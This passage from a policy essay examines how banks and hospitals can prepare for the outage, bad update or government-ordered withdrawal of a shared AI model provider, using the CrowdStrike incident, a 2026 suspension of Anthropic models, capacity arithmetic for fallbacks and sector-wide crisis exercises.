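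Most regulators outside finance have no power over technology suppliers. But much of DORA's machinery depends only on power over customers, which a health regulator, for example, may already have. If forty hospitals used A's model to sort referral letters, their regulator could:

- require each hospital to name the developer behind every important AI product, and publish a list of the most widely used ones;
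- send A a recommendation, ask for an answer within 60 days and publish the reply;
- restrict hospitals' use of the model if A's answer leaves patients at risk.

A could ignore the letter without being fined, just as it could ignore a recommendation under DORA. But unlike the overseer under DORA, the health regulator can't fine A for withholding information or insist on entering its offices, because those powers need legislation.

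The regulator could copy the American approach through contracts, allowing hospitals to buy an AI product only if the vendor lets inspectors examine its work as if the hospital were doing it. The vendor would have to seek the same promise from A. If only forty hospitals asked, A might refuse, and if the regulator insisted, the hospitals could be left without a useful product. Starting with the vendors would be safer, with the requirement extended to developers once several sectors want the same clause.

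Financial oversight of A might benefit hospitals, because one repair can reach all of A's customers. But it could also hurt them, for example if A kept its old versions only for banks. Before issuing a recommendation, the overseer gives the provider 30 days to describe the effects on customers outside finance. DORA doesn't require the overseer to ask those customers directly. A health regulator should therefore contact the overseer, so that the overseer doesn't hear about hospitals' needs only from A.

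## Preparing for the failure of a shared provider

An overseer can press developer A to plan its updates properly, but A's model may still fail. Three kinds of failure are beyond any customer's control. In an outage, the model stops responding. After a harmful update, it may keep responding but give wrong answers. In a withdrawal, the developer or a government makes the model unavailable, perhaps without saying when it will return. Banks can often wait out an outage, and they can undo an update if the old version still exists. After a withdrawal, they may have to look for a replacement at the same time as the model's other customers.

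### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. The software works so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the computer. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that expected 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the update |
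| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it, 78 minutes later |
| 20 July | Microsoft estimates that 8.5 million computers crashed, under 1% of those running Windows |
| 25 July | CrowdStrike reports over 97% of its Windows installations running again |
| End of July | The figure reaches about 99% |

Withdrawing the update didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Many kept crashing on every restart, so somebody had to go to each one and delete a file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

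Coordination spread the repair instructions quickly. Microsoft published a recovery tool and shared information with Amazon and Google, whose clouds also ran affected machines. CISA passed on guidance and warned that criminals were posing as helpers. Repairs still required a technician at the computer.

Customers also had no say in how CrowdStrike released its detection rules. Many had chosen to run slightly older versions of the software, but that setting didn't cover the rules, which went to everybody at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty rules to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. CrowdStrike promised staged releases afterwards, but a group of large customers could have asked for them earlier.

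Recovery from a bad model update should be quicker, since the developer makes the repair on its own servers.

### The model that disappeared for 19 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

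| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with three cloud hosts to follow |

Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. The reason for the order is known mainly from Anthropic, which wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics. The company understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of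 people" over a narrow flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found the flaw. Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. That cooperation probably shortened the suspension. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating how severe such flaws are. The scale might give governments a clearer idea of when to act.

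Ordinary customers do not appear to have taken part in those talks. They had no warning and no date for the model's return, and promises of advance notice don't help when a government order takes effect immediately. The restored Fable 5 also had a new filter that blocked more harmless requests during routine programming and passed them to an older model, so a careful customer would have had to test it again.

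Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but switching took some work. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify the models behind aliases, automatic routing and vendors' products, and to check whether a substitute needed new validation. The firm considered the order especially important for companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically. The forty banks' vendors would have been fairly safe if they had used fixed versions and given 60 days' notice of changes, because none would have moved to Fable 5 within three days of its release.

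### Thirty-two plans and one spare model

Suppose each of the forty banks sends its AI assistant 500 complaints a week. Developer A handles 16,000 complaints a week for thirty-two banks, and developer B handles 4,000 for the other eight. B can handle up to 6,000 a week in total.

Suppose 32 banks use provider A, and each plans to switch to provider B if A fails. Each bank needs 2.5 units of capacity and B has 10 to spare, so a bank that checks its plan alone will find four times the capacity it needs. But if A fails, all 32 banks will need a total of 80 units from B at once. B can serve only four of them, which leaves the other 28 without a fallback.

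The outcome could be worse if B doesn't limit the newcomers, because it would then face 100 units of demand with capacity for 30. If it serves requests at random, everybody gets 30% of their work done, including the eight banks that originally chose B. Software often resends failed requests, which would add to the load.

Even the estimate of 10 spare units is optimistic, because B presumably sells to hospitals and shops too, and they may also be planning to switch to B.

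Several popular models did fail together on 3 September 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down that morning in the United States, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), from a Slovenian technology magazine, adds Google's Gemini and gives local times. Claude slowed badly at 15:23 and Anthropic installed a fix at 18:16. ChatGPT's trouble ran from 16:43 to 18:55. A firm that used either one as the fallback for the other therefore had 93 minutes with problems at both. (Monitor remarks that, surprisingly, the world didn't stop.)

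*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, though these figures count only people who complained, not everyone affected. Users of one service may have rushed to the next and overloaded it, but this is a guess. *Alla tre stora chattbotar låg nere samtidigt* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that nobody had established a common cause four days after the outages.

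### What a better fallback costs

The banks have four main remedies. The prices are invented, but they follow from earlier figures where possible:

| Remedy | Cost per bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second model, tested in advance | $50,000 once, plus tests of new versions | B still has room for only four more banks |
| Reserved capacity at B | $10,000 a year, plus the second model | Sits idle, and may fail with A |
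| Smaller model run in-house | $30,000 a year | More errors, and someone has to maintain it |
| Sorting by hand | $333 a week while it lasts | Needs staff who still know how |

The $50,000 is each bank's share of the cost of rebuilding eight vendors' products to work with B. It pays for a tested way to switch to B, which saves months, but it doesn't reserve any capacity there. To reserve capacity, the banks would have to pay B to keep 80 units free. A earns $20,000 a year from each bank's assistant, or $8,000 per unit. If B charged half as much per unit for reserved capacity, the banks would pay a total of $320,000 a year. The contract should forbid B from selling the same reserve to another sector.

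A bank that runs a small model on its own computers avoids the queue at B. If the bank has downloaded the model, the developer can't switch it off either. But the small model might misfile 5% of fraud reports, compared with under 1% for A's usual version, and staff may forget how to start it if the bank never uses it. The coordinating body could run one for everybody at lower cost, but everybody would then depend on that body as a shared provider.

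For this product, people are the best fallback. Staff can sort 500 complaints a week in just over eight hours, at a minute each. A 19-day withdrawal would cost a bank about $900, and reserved capacity would be cheaper only if A were unavailable for more than 30 weeks a year. If staff must also write the replies that the assistant used to draft, at ten minutes each, the work grows to about 92 hours a week, which would take more than two full-time employees. A bank that has already moved those employees elsewhere can't use this plan.

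People couldn't manually replace a system that checks thousands of payments a minute. Reserved capacity makes more sense there, as long as it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each have an outage on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If both rent from one cloud company that fails on 0.5% of days, they fail together on nearly two days a year. Choosing a developer in another country doesn't guarantee independence, since Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began in Virginia and disrupted Lloyds Bank in Britain.

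A government order can have the same effect as the failure of a shared cloud. If the forty banks are in the EU and both developers are American, one export restriction could cut off A and B at the same time. Of the remedies here, only the smaller model and manual work would still work, and the smaller model only if the bank doesn't run it on computers rented from an American cloud.

### The order of work

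Most of the coordinating body's procedure has to exist before anything breaks:

1. Agree which work comes first. The thirty-two banks receive about 1,600 fraud reports a week, which would need eight of B's ten spare units. But finding those reports is the assistant's job, so the banks need a cruder method, such as a box on the complaint form that asks whether money is missing. B must agree to accept only those complaints, and to protect its existing customers. Ranking complaints rather than banks should also worry competition lawyers less.
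2. Appoint one contact with A, and a deputy. That person asks what has failed, whether the old version still works and when A will next report, then tells all thirty-two banks at fixed times. The phone line shouldn't run on the cloud that A uses.
3. Decide who may declare a sector-wide event. One officer at the body could do so when customers of three different vendors have had no answers for 30 minutes, or when tests show that an update is misfiling fraud reports. The officer shouldn't need the largest banks' permission. A day of unnecessary hand-sorting would cost the sector about $2,100, so it is better to declare too early than too late. The same officer declares the end.
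4. Test the fallbacks together. Four banks switch to B in the first hour, then another four, with B's engineers watching. The second group exposes the problem that thirty-two separate tests would miss.
5. Review what happened within a month, and give each repair an owner and a date.

After a harmful update, the banks also recheck what the new version sorted, as they would for any reported fault.

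### Exercises across a whole sector

Finance has practised the later steps for years, mostly with scenarios involving cyberattacks and infrastructure failures. Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) describes a British exercise in which 29 firms and market infrastructures dealt with a long outage at a globally important bank. The exercise tested the sector response framework, the industry's plan for coordinating in a crisis. QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise* reports that 50 regulated firms took part in SIMEX 22, a two-day exercise.

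The next exercise in the series simulated an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole financial sector had to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024). The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint body of authorities and industry that also wrote guidance on AI, develops these exercises. It must then turn the findings into something firms can use, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22 a two day market wide simulation exercise*.

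Exercises expose weaknesses, but the lessons may not reach the people who answer the phone. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that the Bank's test found customer relationship managers and other first responders might not know the sector response framework, although senior staff had been rehearsing it for years. Giving the complaints desk a single page with the officer's phone number may help the forty banks more than a second day of simulation.

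The G7 countries have extended joint exercises across borders. Their 2024 exercise simulated a large cyberattack in every member country and involved 23 financial authorities as well as private firms, according to Banque de France's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross border coordination exercise*. They held another on 18 May 2026 and plan to hold them more often, US Treasury (2026) announced. A G7 paper of December 2025 includes suppliers among those who should respond together, but ABA Banking Journal (2025) notes that its principles aren't regulatory expectations, so an AI developer can decline to take part.

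In October 2026, G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI, in which participants talk through a crisis. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, describes scenarios much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers already model. Officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The banks should ask for a scenario in which A's model becomes unavailable without an attack. The exercise could still miss the capacity problem, since thirty-two people can each say "we switch to B" without anyone adding up the load on B.

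### Sheltered Harbor

The Hamilton Series of exercises, in which American banks and government agencies practised responding to cyberattacks, led the industry to set up a permanent non-profit scheme, Sheltered Harbor, in 2015. The scheme prepares for an attack that destroys both a bank's records and its ordinary backups.

Sheltered Harbor writes a standard for backing up customer account data and certifies banks that meet it, but doesn't hold the data. Every night, a participating bank copies its essential account data into a standard format, encrypts it and stores it in a vault cut off from the bank's own network, where nobody can alter it. The bank also chooses a restoration platform in advance, such as another bank or a processing company. If the bank loses its own systems, that platform loads the data so that customers can see their balances and access their money.

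The common format is the part most worth copying. Each vendor could store its instructions, filters and test results every night in a form that another vendor could load. That would help if a vendor collapsed, and would shorten a move to B's model. But the vault couldn't contain A's model, because A won't give its parameters to forty banks. The vault also wouldn't add capacity. If twenty banks chose the same restoration platform and lost their systems in one attack, they would have to queue for it, as they would for developer B.
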